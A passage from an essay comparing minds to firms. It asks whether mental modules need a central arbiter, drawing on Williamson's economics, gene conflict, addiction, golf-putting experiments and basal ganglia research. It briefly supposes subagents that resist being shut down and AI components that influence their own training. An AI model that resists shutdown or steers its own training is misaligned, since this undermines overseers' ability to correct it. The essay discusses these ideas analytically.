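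The model also contains an arbiter, the chooser, which makes the final decision but can select only from what the advisers offer. Bisin and Iantchev present their results as support for planner-doer models. They show that a chooser whose advisers recommend different degrees of restraint can approximate Thaler and Shefrin's planner. Loosely joined modules are therefore compatible with unity of authority. Bisin and Iantchev do not test whether modules could do without a chooser, because they compare the modular design only with the connected one.

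### Are the links really weak?

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought that most systems in nature are. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, finds that view of nature a little optimistic. Real systems have links that cut across their parts, and Cilliers points out that these links are nonlinear, so a small change can have a disproportionate effect. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, had already found results like Ando and Simon's for one kind of nonlinear economic system. The approximation can therefore hold in a nonlinear system, but brains may not behave like the economies Fisher studied.

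Even in a linear system, the links between blocks have to be quite weak. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed how the accuracy of the approximation depends on both the blocks and the strength of the links between them. Suppose each cubicle in the building gave a weight of 0.1, instead of 0.01, to each cubicle in the other room, with 0.5 for itself and 0.3 for its neighbour. The difference between the rooms would then fall from 16 degrees to about 3.5 in the first three hours, which is too fast to treat the rooms as independent even for an afternoon.

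Distance is a poor guide to the strength of links in a brain. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions between distant places. Finding a brain's modules therefore requires measuring which parts affect one another. Researchers have looked for such modules in brains and in artificial networks, with mixed results.

A second doubt is whether the modules are in the mind or only in our description of it. Simon raised this problem himself, observing that people asked to draw a face usually begin with the outline, then add the eyes and mouth, then the details of each. Information stored this way includes little about how a detail of one feature relates to a detail of another. Scientists who describe minds as sets of modules may lose the same kind of information. Simon wondered whether we understand the world because it is nested, or whether it looks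 nested because we fail to notice whatever is not. He thought the first explanation was at least half true, because evolution tends to produce nested systems.

Ando and Simon's result suggests a way to test whether the modules are real. If they are, a disturbance to one module should settle inside it before it has much effect elsewhere. If the boundaries exist only in the description, the disturbance should cross them as easily as it spreads within them.

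### Changes that need two parts at once

Modules can be real and still prevent improvement. Simon used a safe to illustrate the benefits of solving a problem in parts. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. But this works only because the right setting for each dial does not depend on the others.

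Suppose an animal hunts by day using its eyes but could hunt by night using its ears. One module controls when it hunts and another controls which sense it relies on. The table shows how much food it catches.

| | Eyes | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 5 | 2 |
| **Night** | 1 | 8 |

Either change alone makes the animal worse off, so modules that improve separately will leave it hunting by day, even though making both changes would bring it 3 more units. The modules could solve this by bargaining if one proposed the joint change and the other trusted the result. An arbiter could solve it by ordering both changes, if it thought of combining them.

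Langlois describes a similar problem at the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford's team was reinventing how to make parts while it developed the moving assembly line. The company would have liked to use outside suppliers, but it would have had to keep explaining each new idea and persuading them to go along with it, so it made far more of its own parts. Langlois argues that as an industry settles down, standards emerge and independent suppliers can take over again. The mental counterpart would be an arbiter that is most useful while a person is learning to do something in a completely new way, and has less to do once the new way has become routine.

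## Whether the parts of a mind can be opportunistic

Williamson treats command mainly as a remedy for opportunism. If the parts of a mind cannot cheat one another, his main argument for giving them an arbiter fails. Rival views of the mind differ on whether they can. Ngo's subagents would exaggerate their wishes if a vote rewarded it, whereas Bisin and Iantchev's advisers are sometimes wrong but never lie.

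### Four requirements

A part of a mind is opportunistic, by analogy with Williamson's dishonest traders, if it has an interest that differs from the whole mind's, has information that other parts lack, can misreport or withhold something they need, and gains by doing so. An employee who exaggerates how long a job takes meets all four conditions. A part without wishes can still gain if cheating makes it more likely to survive, spread or grow stronger.

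Two parts can oppose each other without meeting the first requirement. The body has separate sensors for being too hot and too cold, and they push it in opposite directions. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), the philosopher Spurrett points out that nobody would say one sensor wants the body to freeze and the other wants it to overheat. Both serve the animal's single interest in staying at a safe temperature. For Spurrett, parts are agents in conflict only if they have different interests in what the whole does and can act on those differences.

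### Genes and cells

The clearest conflicts of interest inside an animal are between the genes from its mother and the genes from its father. Spurrett explains them with an example from the biologist David Haig. Bob and Maddy have the same mother but different fathers. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy, but a gene that he got from his father has none. Suppose that helping Maddy would reduce Bob's reproductive success by 1 unit and increase hers by 3. Natural selection on his mother's genes would favour helping, because half of 3 is more than 1, while selection on his father's genes would favour not helping.

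This matters only if a gene can act differently depending on which parent it came from. Some genes can, because of *genomic imprinting*, in which chemical marks made in the egg or sperm change how active a gene is in the offspring. In *Intragenomic politics* (2006), Haig proposes that the genes affecting a child's demands on its mother form two "parties", one for more demand and one for less. Haig also suggests, in *Genomic Imprinting* on Edge, that such conflicts may help explain why people have so much trouble making up their minds.

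Experiments on mice give this idea some support. In *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*, Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018) offered mice a small drink of diluted condensed milk after one second or twice as much after a delay of up to 16 seconds. Mice without a working paternal copy of the gene Grb10 chose the larger drink more often than normal mice. In an earlier experiment, mice lacking the product of the maternal gene Nesp chose it less often. Haig's theory would predict these opposite effects. However, the Grb10 mice already chose the larger drink more often in the first part of each session, when both drinks came after one second, and the gap did not reliably widen as the delay grew, so the gene may affect something other than patience.

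Spurrett accepts that the genes conflict but denies that the finished brain must be in conflict too. If a father's genes make a baby cry more and a mother's genes make it cry less, the baby ends up with one tendency to cry, somewhere in between. He thinks genes could at most shift the balance between brain systems that already exist for other reasons.

Imprinted genes therefore have distinct interests and something to gain. They can also withhold, in a crude way. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (2017) describes how a contest between two copies of a gene can end with one copy silent and the other active at the level that suits it. But this contest takes place over the many generations in which the brain's design evolves, and it doesn't require any brain system to mislead another when a person makes a decision.

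Cancer cells come closer to meeting the whole test. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so their genetic interests are identical at first. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) explains that mutations build up as cells divide, until the interests of a cancer and the body diverge. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating on the rules that let cells live together, such as limits on division and the sharing of resources. They report that cancer occurs in virtually all vertebrates. Cancer cells can send signals that make the body grow new blood vessels, which is much like falsely reporting a need.

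Aktipis and colleagues add that this cheating need not be an evolved strategy. It also differs from hold-up, because a tumour takes resources but cannot offer to stop in return for better terms. Cancer shows that parts of a body can come to exploit it, but the remedy is to detect and destroy the cheats, which is different from settling disputes between drives.

### Cravings, flattering memories and leftover goals

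Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, treat a craving as a source of mistakes rather than a rival interest, even though it seems to pursue something the rest of the person doesn't want. In their model, a person has one set of preferences and two modes of thinking. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including how using a drug today will affect her future cravings. Cues that she associates with the drug can put her into a hot mode, in which she takes it regardless of her preferences.

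Suppose an evening with old friends is worth 5 units to her and a relapse would do her 20 units of harm. If there is a 40% chance the evening will put her into the hot mode, the expected harm is 8, so she stays home. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 2, so she goes. She manages the craving much as she would an allergy, by avoiding whatever sets it off.

Bernheim and Rangel rely partly on research that separates wanting from liking. Addictive drugs act strongly on the brain's dopamine system. Rats with an impaired dopamine system still react normally to sweet and bitter tastes, which is evidence against the earlier view that this system produces pleasure. People may therefore come to want a drug more without enjoying it more.

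A craving falsely conveys that the drug will be worth having. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, no part of the mind gains from this error, so a craving meets the third requirement but not the first or fourth. But in Ainslie's theory, the interest in smoking does gain, because each cigarette rewards the behaviour that obtained it. Whether a craving counts as opportunistic therefore depends on which theory is right.

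Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, treat one example of motivated reasoning as honest error, though such reasoning looks like deceit. In a survey they cite, more than 80% of American college students placed themselves in the safer half of drivers. Some bad drivers may lack the skill to notice their mistakes, and people unknowingly remember their own performance more generously than other people's.

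If one part of the mind edits a memory before another part uses it, the first part has private information and misreports it. It is less clear that the first part has an interest of its own, because a flattering belief may help the whole person, for example by making her more confident with others. In that case she is deceiving herself without any part of her exploiting the rest.

A part of the mind may also keep pursuing a goal that the mind has dropped. Suppose a man who is cold decides to light a fire, finds no matches and puts on a jumper instead. The part of his mind that was looking for matches should now stop. A *managed* subagent works within limits set by the process that started it, and that process can alter it or shut it down. An *unmanaged* subagent could keep looking for matches and resist attempts to stop it. But the limits used to manage subagents often rule out useful ideas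 along with bad ones.

Drug habits are a possible example of a leftover goal. Bernheim and Rangel report that many people keep taking a drug compulsively after the high has weakened, and that the routines for getting and taking it become automatic with practice. Such a routine has, in effect, an aim that no longer serves the person. But it conceals nothing, and it would run the same way whether or not another part of the mind was checking on it. AI researchers also discuss whether the components an AI system learns in training might influence their own further training, which would give those components something to gain.

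### Whether the parts share the fate of the whole

A general reason to expect little opportunism inside a mind is that the parts of a brain live and die together. A fear system that kept an animal hiding until it starved would die with the animal. Learning can have a similar effect if it strengthens parts only when the whole animal does well.

The same reasoning applies even to genes, whose interests do conflict. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled selfish genes that spread by pushing a trait away from what is best for the animal. Most of the animal's other genes lose by this, so natural selection favours any gene that suppresses the selfish one. They found that greater distortion made suppression more likely and faster. Selection also tends to make selfish genes more extreme, which exposes them to suppression. Cooperation may not require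 complete alignment. Biologists often explain cooperation within animals by noting that most animals grow from a single cell and set their reproductive cells apart from the rest, but Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that many organisms thrive without either feature.

Some critics doubt that the parts of a mind are agents at all. Saying that a circuit in the visual system wants to find edges predicts nothing that a description of its wiring would not. If most parts are like this, it makes no sense to ask whether they are honest.

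The main reply is that selection acting on the whole is too coarse to align every part. In Scott and West's model, suppression of a selfish gene spreads only if it reduces the animal's offspring by less than the gene's distortion does. In one example, suppression reduces offspring by 15%, so a selfish gene that reduces them by 14% can survive. Scott and West expect suppression to do much less harm than this in nature, which would leave only small distortions. By analogy, a mind would tolerate any misbehaviour that did less harm than preventing it would, as a shop tolerates some pilfering when preventing it would cost more than the stolen goods.

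This reply shows that parts may have slightly different aims from the whole, but it doesn't show that they will deceive one another. Deceit would be more likely if a part were rewarded for its own results. Suppose the hunger circuit grows stronger whenever its signal leads to food, and other circuits can't check how much food the animal needs. Learning would then favour exaggerated signals, even though nothing in the brain intended to deceive. If the circuit grew stronger only when the whole animal did well, exaggeration would tend to disappear. This extends Williamson's idea of incentive intensity to brains. The impulsive system in Brocas and Carrillo's model does have information that other parts can't check, but the model assumes that the system is selfish and doesn't explain how learning would make it so.

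None of the evidence from genes, cancers, cravings, flattering memories and habits is a clear case of one brain system meeting all four requirements in its dealings with another. Opportunism within a mind is possible, but it is a weak basis for a theory of unified minds.

### Honest disagreement

Williamson expected honest groups to settle their differences without haggling. Foss and Weber reply that honest people can still have different goals. Even when they share a goal, they may see the situation differently, because people with limited time and attention rely on simplified pictures of the world, which Foss and Weber call frames.

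They give the example of a drug company in which "PC" means "placebo control" to the researchers, "preclinical" to the staff who deal with regulators, and "personal computer" to the technicians. Such differences can cause expensive conflicts without any bad faith. Colleagues may interpret a project differently, each believe they are responsible for the same task, or disagree about who deserves the credit. When two people both take charge of a task, each may accuse the other of opportunism.

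Something similar can happen in a brain. Bernheim and Rangel describe a hiker who sees a long stick that looks like a snake. A fast pathway carries the information to the amygdala, a structure that helps to start quick responses to danger, and he stops or leaps away before he has consciously thought about it. A slower pathway through the cortex allows a more considered response. The two pathways can treat the same stick differently, but neither misleads the other, and the fast one affects behaviour first only because of its speed.

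However, Foss and Weber's conflicts all take place inside firms that already have managers. Their theory compares ways of organising a hierarchy, and they expect each way to reduce some conflicts and increase others. Organising people by function, for instance, makes them less likely to claim the same task but more likely to misunderstand one another. The theory shows that honest disagreement can be costly, but a case for command would also have to show that an arbiter reduces the cost.

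Foss and Weber also predict that two groups in a firm will have fewer conflicts of this kind when each has made investments that depend on the other, because they feel that they will succeed or fail together. Williamson treats heavy mutual dependence between firms as a reason to replace bargaining with command, but it may help honest parties get on. This effect probably does not carry over to brain systems, since it depends on how people feel about belonging to a group.

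### Authority among people who agree

Other economists have tried to explain command directly, without assuming dishonesty. In *Communications Costs and Authority*, Harm (2007) points out that Williamson's theory doesn't explain why two firms that merge because they keep haggling should then have one manager instead of two. Harm answers that people with a common mission still hold different beliefs, and explaining them to one another takes time.

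Suppose three friends on a sailing boat disagree about which of two harbours is nearer. Choosing the wrong one would add an hour to their trip. If one of them decides alone, the choice has a 60% chance of being right. A discussion would raise this to 80%, saving 12 minutes on average, but the discussion itself would take 20 minutes. They do better to let one person decide, even though all three want the same thing and trust one another completely.

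Harm thinks that authority makes a group more flexible in the short run but hurts it more in the long run, because the leader's ideas crowd out everyone else's. Choosing a leader is also difficult, because the disagreement that gives the friends a reason to have a captain also gives each of them a reason to object to whoever gets the job. If this applies to minds, it suggests that an arbiter is most useful for quick decisions, and that a mind always relying on one would be slow to discover that the arbiter's beliefs were wrong.

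Harm builds on a mathematical model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which a team of equals may break up if its members disagree. Authority helps by keeping them together. This advantage doesn't apply to the parts of a mind, which cannot leave.

### One goal and limited attention

Members of an organisation may need coordination even if they would all agree once they had the same information. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, survey models of such organisations. The oldest is team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. Let *x* be the state of the world, *y*ᵢ what member *i* observes of it, and αᵢ the rule that tells her what to do when she observes it. The team chooses the rules that maximise

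E[ω(*x*, α₁(*y*₁), …, αₙ(*y*ₙ))],

which is the average value of a result, ω, that all the members care about equally.

One such arrangement is management by exception, in which members act alone until one of them notices something unusual and calls a meeting. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. One order in ten is unusual, and they lose 8 on it if they don't discuss it. They lose 2 by holding a discussion, which prevents the larger loss.

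| Arrangement | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
| Discuss every order | 2.0 |
| Never discuss | 0.8 |
| Discuss only unusual orders | 0.2 |

The cooks need to coordinate only occasionally, and neither has to be in charge. Authority becomes useful when exchanging information takes a lot of time or effort. Garicano and Prat credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with the argument that it is then easier for one person to decide than for everyone to learn what everyone else knows.

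Giving one member of a team more accurate information can never make the expected result worse, because she could always act as she did before. Better information can make the result worse between rivals, since one may use it to exploit the other. If the parts of a mind form a team, only the resources needed for communication should limit how much information they share. If they are opportunistic, some parts should withhold or distort information even when sharing it would take few resources. In principle, researchers could use this difference to test for internal opportunism.

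Other models in the survey explain why a team might have managers. John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom described managers who divide resources among units but have limited time to study each one. Extra managers are useful because more thought can go into each decision. The best number of managers rises with their ability and then falls, because poor managers are not worth their wages and a few excellent ones can do all the useful work. If this holds for minds, a mind with greater ability would not necessarily have more parts devoted to central control.

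Garicano and Prat acknowledge that team theory calculates the benefit of an arrangement for sharing information but not the resources the arrangement would use. Later models include some of these, such as the time needed to process reports or acquire knowledge. Shared goals and limited attention can therefore by themselves justify an arbiter, a meeting or a fixed rule, depending on which uses the fewest resources.

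### What survives of Williamson's prediction

If the parts of a mind are only weakly opportunistic, they face little risk of hold-up. Their mutual dependence is then no longer a reason for command, because honest parts can safely depend on one another. An arbiter would not need to punish them or check whether their reports were true.

Williamson's argument about coordinated adaptation holds even if the parts of a mind are not opportunistic. The parts of a car door have to change together even if every supplier is honest, and an animal's hunting hours and the sense it hunts by also have to change together. An arbiter is most useful when such a change is urgent and the parts cannot easily exchange the information that shows why it is needed.

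The two reasons for command lead to different predictions about what happens when parts communicate better. The arbiter should usually have less to do if the parts are honest, but it should keep more of its work if they are opportunistic, because a faster channel carries false reports as easily as true ones.

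## Why an arbiter cannot simply leave the parts alone

If an arbiter could act only on the urgent or joint changes where it is useful and leave everything else to the parts, adding one to a mind would never do harm. The same argument implies that expanding a firm would never do harm, which economists know is false because no firm has taken over the whole economy. Their explanations show how central power can do harm even in well-meaning hands.

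### The puzzle

Suppose a carmaker and a press shop each earn 50 a year. The carmaker buys the press shop, tells its manager to carry on as before, and keeps the price of door panels the same. Together they should still earn 100, or 102 if they save 2 by sharing a car park. The carmaker can also overrule the press shop whenever that would raise their joint profit. Williamson called this arrangement selective intervention. If it worked, any merger could match the separate firms and usually beat them, so one firm would run everything.

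Coase's answer was that the people at the top would have too much to do. Williamson made a similar argument in 1967, based on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Reports and orders that pass through many layers of management should become distorted in the same way. But Williamson later realised that this explains only why running everything from the top is inefficient, since a head office that leaves a division alone doesn't need all of that division's reports.

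By the same reasoning, fully integrating a mind would have no drawbacks. An arbiter could have power over hunger, fear, vision and every habit, but let each operate as it would alone and intervene only when that would benefit the whole mind. Such a mind could do anything that a coalition or a set of loosely joined modules could do, and sometimes more. Even an arbiter with limited attention could manage this, because it would attend only to the few cases that needed it. Anyone who thinks central control has drawbacks must explain why having unused power over a part differs from having no power over it.

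### An owner who stays

Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, finds that all the main explanations share an idea from newer theories of contracts, that the owner goes on making decisions after both sides have signed. In older theories, the owner offers the manager a contract and then takes no further part, so only the manager's behaviour matters. The carmaker can tell the press shop to act as if the two were still separate, but it cannot bind itself to do the same. The manager now deals with an owner who has powers an ordinary customer lacks.

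Crémer points out that the puzzle also works in reverse. Why would two firms ever need to merge, if they could sign a contract to behave as if they had? The same answer applies, because each firm keeps its own powers after signing. By analogy, a coalition that agrees to behave as if it had an arbiter differs from a mind that has one.

### What the owner can do

Williamson imagined that the press shop's former owner stays on as manager, keeps the division's profits, and obeys any order to change the product. Even this arrangement creates problems on both sides. The manager no longer owns the machines, so he can raise his profits by overworking them and neglecting maintenance. The carmaker controls the accounts, so it can lower the price it pays for panels or charge the division for more of the company's costs. Even an honest carmaker has trouble if it can't easily prove its honesty, because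 a manager who suspects manipulation has less reason to work hard. Firms therefore turn to salaries and inspections, which lower incentive intensity. Williamson also thought managers overestimate their ability to handle complicated problems, and so interfere too often.

Michael Riordan's 1990 model, which Crémer summarises, centres on control of the accounts. Suppose an owner promises a manager a bonus of 50 if the division's costs stay below 200, and they come to 190. The owner can add 15 of head-office rent to the division's costs and pay nothing. The manager foresees this, so the promise does not motivate him. In Riordan's model, bringing the division inside the firm gives the owner better information but makes such promises ineffective.

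Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a printer has agreed to print a book once and the publisher wants more copies, whoever owns the press decides whether to print them. Grossman and Hart assume that the two will then bargain to an efficient decision, but the owner of the press gets better terms, and this affects what each does before they bargain. The argument does not rely on either of them giving a false account.

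Suppose the printer can spend 12 on training that would add 20 to the value of their joint work. If she had the press but no deal with this publisher, the training would still be worth 10 to her. The publisher can spend 16 on preparing books for this press, which would add 30 to the joint value. If he had the press but no deal with this printer, that preparation would still be worth 10 to him. Without a deal, whoever lacks the press gets nothing from their investment. As in the hold-up example, they split equally whatever a deal adds.

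| Owner of the press | Printer's return on spending 12 | Publisher's return on spending 16 | Who invests | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 10 + 10/2 = 15 | 30/2 = 15 | Printer | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Publisher | 20/2 = 10 | 10 + 20/2 = 20 | Publisher | 30 − 16 = 14 |

The publisher should own the press in this case, but then the pair lose the benefit of the printer's training. If both invested, they would gain 22. The publisher cannot solve this by promising to act as if the printer still owned the press, because nobody could list the relevant powers in advance.

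Paul Milgrom and John Roberts emphasised that people inside an organisation spend time lobbying for decisions in their own favour, and that attempts to prevent this can also lead to bad decisions. Head office cannot credibly promise to ignore all lobbying, because everyone knows that it wants to make good decisions and so will want to act on useful information once it has arrived.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is actual control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a project usually approves what a subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. Suppose an employee gains 10 if the firm adopts his idea, and finding one takes effort worth 6. If the boss knows enough to substitute her own plan half the time, he can expect only 5 and doesn't look for an idea. If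 she is busier and substitutes her plan only one time in five, he can expect 8 and starts looking. The firm may therefore get more new ideas when the boss is less well informed.

### Oticon

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried to combine a firm with a market. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, studied the attempt using published accounts and interviews. Oticon's market share had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% in 1987. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished the headquarters departments and most job titles. Any employee could propose a project, people chose which projects to join, and project leaders negotiated pay. People called this arrangement the "spaghetti organisation". It halved Oticon's product development time, and the company's profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994.

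However, a committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project, and afterwards it often stopped projects or changed who worked on them. The committee thought that flexibility required this, but it contradicted what they had told employees about their freedom. At a meeting in 1995, announced as "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that the interruptions seemed arbitrary. From 1996 Oticon brought back more layers of management and adopted a policy of sticking to approved projects. Oticon therefore interfered less with its projects as a more hierarchical company than it had as a market-like one. Foss suggests that extra layers help because top managers then know too little about each project to be tempted to meddle.

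Foss also considered other explanations for the retreat. Nobody kept track of how much time employees had promised to different projects, so project leaders could lose people halfway through. Some teams kept knowledge from their rivals, and some lobbied the committee, as Milgrom and Roberts would have predicted. Foss thought better project management could have solved the scheduling problem, and judged interference to be the most likely main cause.

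This is a plausible reading of one company, but profits rose sharply while the committee was interfering, so the interference did not obviously hurt the company's results. *Temporary Modes of Project-Based Organization within Evolving Organizational Forms* (2011) interprets the spaghetti organisation as a way of getting through a turbulent period. If that is right, abandoning it was not necessarily a sign of failure.

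Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, thinks Williamson goes too far in calling selective intervention impossible, because firms delegate decisions all the time. A manager may let a few bad projects go ahead to protect a reputation for keeping promises. Foss adds that most of Williamson's reasons show that merging has a cost, not that intervening does. The comparison with markets also depends on the courts, because where courts are weak, people inside a firm may keep their promises better than separate firms do.

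Frequent intervention may even help. In the blog post *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes how he and three colleagues studied 528 units across 48 corporate functions, such as IT and personnel, in a European financial company. In functions where people thought headquarters intervened often, units were better at carrying out its strategy. He suggests that people find intervention easier to interpret when it is regular than when it is rare and unexpected. But the study measured how well units carried out plans from above, so it doesn't test whether intervention discourages them from having ideas of their own.

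### Which explanations could apply to a mind

An arbiter with standing power over the parts of a mind is like the owner who stays. Whether it causes similar problems depends on what the parts are like.

| Source of the cost | What the parts must be like | Does it need separate owners? |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected machines (Williamson) | They keep the profits and can leave before the damage matters | Yes |
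| Weaker bargaining position (Grossman and Hart) | They keep separate gains and invest before bargaining | Yes |
| Withheld rewards (Williamson, Riordan) | They work for rewards that they expect | No |
| Lobbying (Milgrom and Roberts) | They gain by swaying the centre | No |
| Lost initiative (Aghion and Tirole) | They gain when the centre adopts their proposals | No |
| Mistaken meddling (Williamson) | They do some things better than the centre can | No |

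The explanations that depend on separate owners are the hardest to apply to minds. Hunger never owned anything it could have sold to an arbiter, and it cannot profit from wearing out the body and then leave it. The doers in Thaler and Shefrin's model come close to the second case, since each can leave the damage to its successors. But they would do so without a planner too, so the damage is a reason for central control rather than a drawback of it.

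Withheld rewards, lobbying and lost initiative can arise whenever a centre can always override the parts and the parts have something of their own to gain. Even a benevolent centre can weaken incentives. Crémer models a worker who tries hard to prove his ability because he cares about his career. If the owner can observe that ability directly, a bad result no longer counts against the worker, so he makes less effort. If the parts of a mind share one goal, as the members of a team do in team theory, none of these three problems arises.

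Most parts of a mind probably don't expect anything, so a circuit that recognises faces won't slacken because an arbiter might take the credit. Learning could still produce a similar result. If an arbiter overrides it in every difficult case, a part that improves by trying things and registering the results gets no practice at those cases, much as a learner driver never masters bends if the instructor always takes the wheel. Each intervention might be right at the time and still leave the part less capable later. This is an inference from the economics that none of these economists makes.

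The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that the arbiter mistakenly interferes with something a part already does better. This can happen even if no part is selfish and no promise is broken. Research on skilled movement provides evidence that such interference can do harm.

### Golfers and footballers

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball to a target 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, each golfer made 20 putts while listening for a particular tone, and another 20 while watching their swing and saying "stop" when the club stopped moving. The order of these two tasks varied. On average, the ball finished 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm when the golfers listened for tones, and 19.4 cm when they watched their swing. The difference between practice and listening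 was not statistically reliable, but watching the swing made the golfers clearly worse.

In a second experiment, ten novice and ten experienced footballers, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones. In one condition they listened for a particular word. In the other they paid attention to which side of the foot was touching the ball, and reported it when they heard a tone. The table gives their average times in seconds.

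| Players and foot | Practice | Attention on the foot | Attention on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attention to the foot slowed the experienced players only when they used their better foot. They did better with their weaker foot when they attended to it, and novices tended to do better with either foot when they did the same. The groups were small. Practice always came first, so comparing the last two columns with each other is safer than comparing them with practice. One proposed explanation is that a beginner controls a movement step by step, whereas long practice joins the steps into one routine. Attention breaks the routine back into steps, which slows it and adds chances for error.

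How people learn a skill also matters. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr taught 54 people to play golf. Some learned normally, some while listening for distracting words, and some in front of a video camera. When Beilock tested them, only the camera group did as well as before. She concluded that self-consciousness causes failure under pressure, and that people can get used to feeling self-conscious. Failure under pressure is weaker evidence than the putting experiment, however, because pressure can also harm performance by distracting people from the task (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011).

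These experiments support the idea that central interference can damage something a part does well, but they don't support Williamson's incentive mechanism. In his theory, the mere possibility of interference can discourage a manager from working hard, even if the owner never interferes. Nothing suggests that an expected loss of reward reduced effort in the golfers' motor systems. The golfers could have watched their swing at any time, yet they putted well when nobody asked them to watch it, so the harm came from the interference itself.

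In this respect the results are encouraging for selective intervention, because attention helped weak skills and harmed strong ones. An arbiter that could tell them apart would do well to supervise the weaker left foot and leave the right one alone. The difficulty is knowing when to step in, which is a problem of bounded rationality rather than of keeping a promise to stay out. It is also unclear how closely conscious attention resembles an arbiter, since Beilock and colleagues asked people to monitor a movement, not to overrule it.

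### Could a mind bind its own arbiter?

A mind that could rewrite itself might limit its arbiter by giving it no power over parts that work well by themselves. Williamson compared this kind of remedy to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A firm could similarly refuse any merger that promised only small benefits, because its managers would later be tempted to meddle.

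Foss describes two ways for managers to commit themselves not to interfere. They can stay ignorant of the details, or they can make interference harmful to themselves, for example by announcing a policy that would be embarrassing to break. A mind that could rewrite itself could go further and remove the connection through which the arbiter influences a part, but it would then also lose the benefits of intervention.

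Suppose that four kinds of emergency each occur once a year, and that intervention is worth 50 in each. An unrestricted arbiter gains 200 from them but loses 300 by intervening mistakenly at other times, so the mind would be better off by 100 without it. If the mind could foresee three of the emergencies and allow intervention only in those, it would gain 150, but the arbiter could do nothing about the fourth. If the rule also allowed intervention in "anything similar", something would have to decide what counted as similar, and if the arbiter decided, it could stretch the rule. Grossman and Hart's argument applies here too, because somebody has to control whatever the rule leaves open.

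The restriction must also hold even if the mind can rewrite itself. If the arbiter controls the rewriting, it can remove the restriction as easily as it accepted it. Odysseus could rely on the ropes because his crew had wax in their ears and orders not to untie him. A mind would need a safeguard that the arbiter could not change, and this safeguard would then ultimately determine the arbiter's powers. Making the safeguard more secure would also make a badly chosen rule harder to correct.

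If the parts respond to what they expect, they must also be able to tell that the restriction on the arbiter is real. This might be easier in a mind than in a firm. An honest owner may be unable to prove that he has not manipulated the accounts, but parts that could inspect the arbiter's workings could confirm that it had no power to interfere. Parts that do not form expectations would not need this proof and would benefit as soon as the interference stopped.

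## Whether brains choose actions centrally

The drawbacks of an arbiter matter to animals only if their brains contain one. Movement is the obvious place to look for one, because hunger and fear can require incompatible movements. Neuroscientists disagree about whether one structure resolves such conflicts or many regions resolve them together.

### Ninety links or twenty

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, evolved in vertebrates as a central switch for choosing actions. These structures receive signals from almost the whole cortex, and their output reaches the areas that control movement.

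Suppose several systems need the same muscles and nothing central decides between them. Each system could inhibit every other through a direct link. The most active system would then quieten the others, which would inhibit it less in return, so a small lead would soon give it sole control. Connecting *n* systems this way takes *n*(*n* − 1) links, whereas a central switch needs only 2*n*, one to and one from each system. Redgrave and colleagues took this comparison from earlier work on animal behaviour and robots.

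| Competing systems | Links with mutual inhibition | Links with a central switch | Extra links for one more system (mutual / central) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 / 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 / 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 / 2 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 | 100 / 2 |

The argument for a central switch resembles Coase's argument for firms, except that the switch saves nerve fibres and energy instead of the cost of haggling. As with firms, central control is better only in some cases. Two systems do better without a switch, three do equally well either way, and four or more do better with one.

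Coase also counted the costs of management, but the table leaves out the corresponding drawbacks of a central switch. A switch takes energy to run, signals need time to reach it, and damage to it could affect every choice. The table's comparison also holds only if every system conflicts with every other. If each of the ten systems conflicted with only two others, direct inhibition would need 20 links, the same as a switch. A nearly decomposable brain would therefore benefit less from a switch, except where many systems need the same muscles.

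Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia use mutual inhibition internally. If so, the switch would avoid long links by bringing the competition into one place, where the links can be short, but it may not reduce the total number of links by much.

Their second reason for a separate switch is that evolution can then change how an animal eats or runs without also changing how it chooses between the two.

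### Releasing the brake

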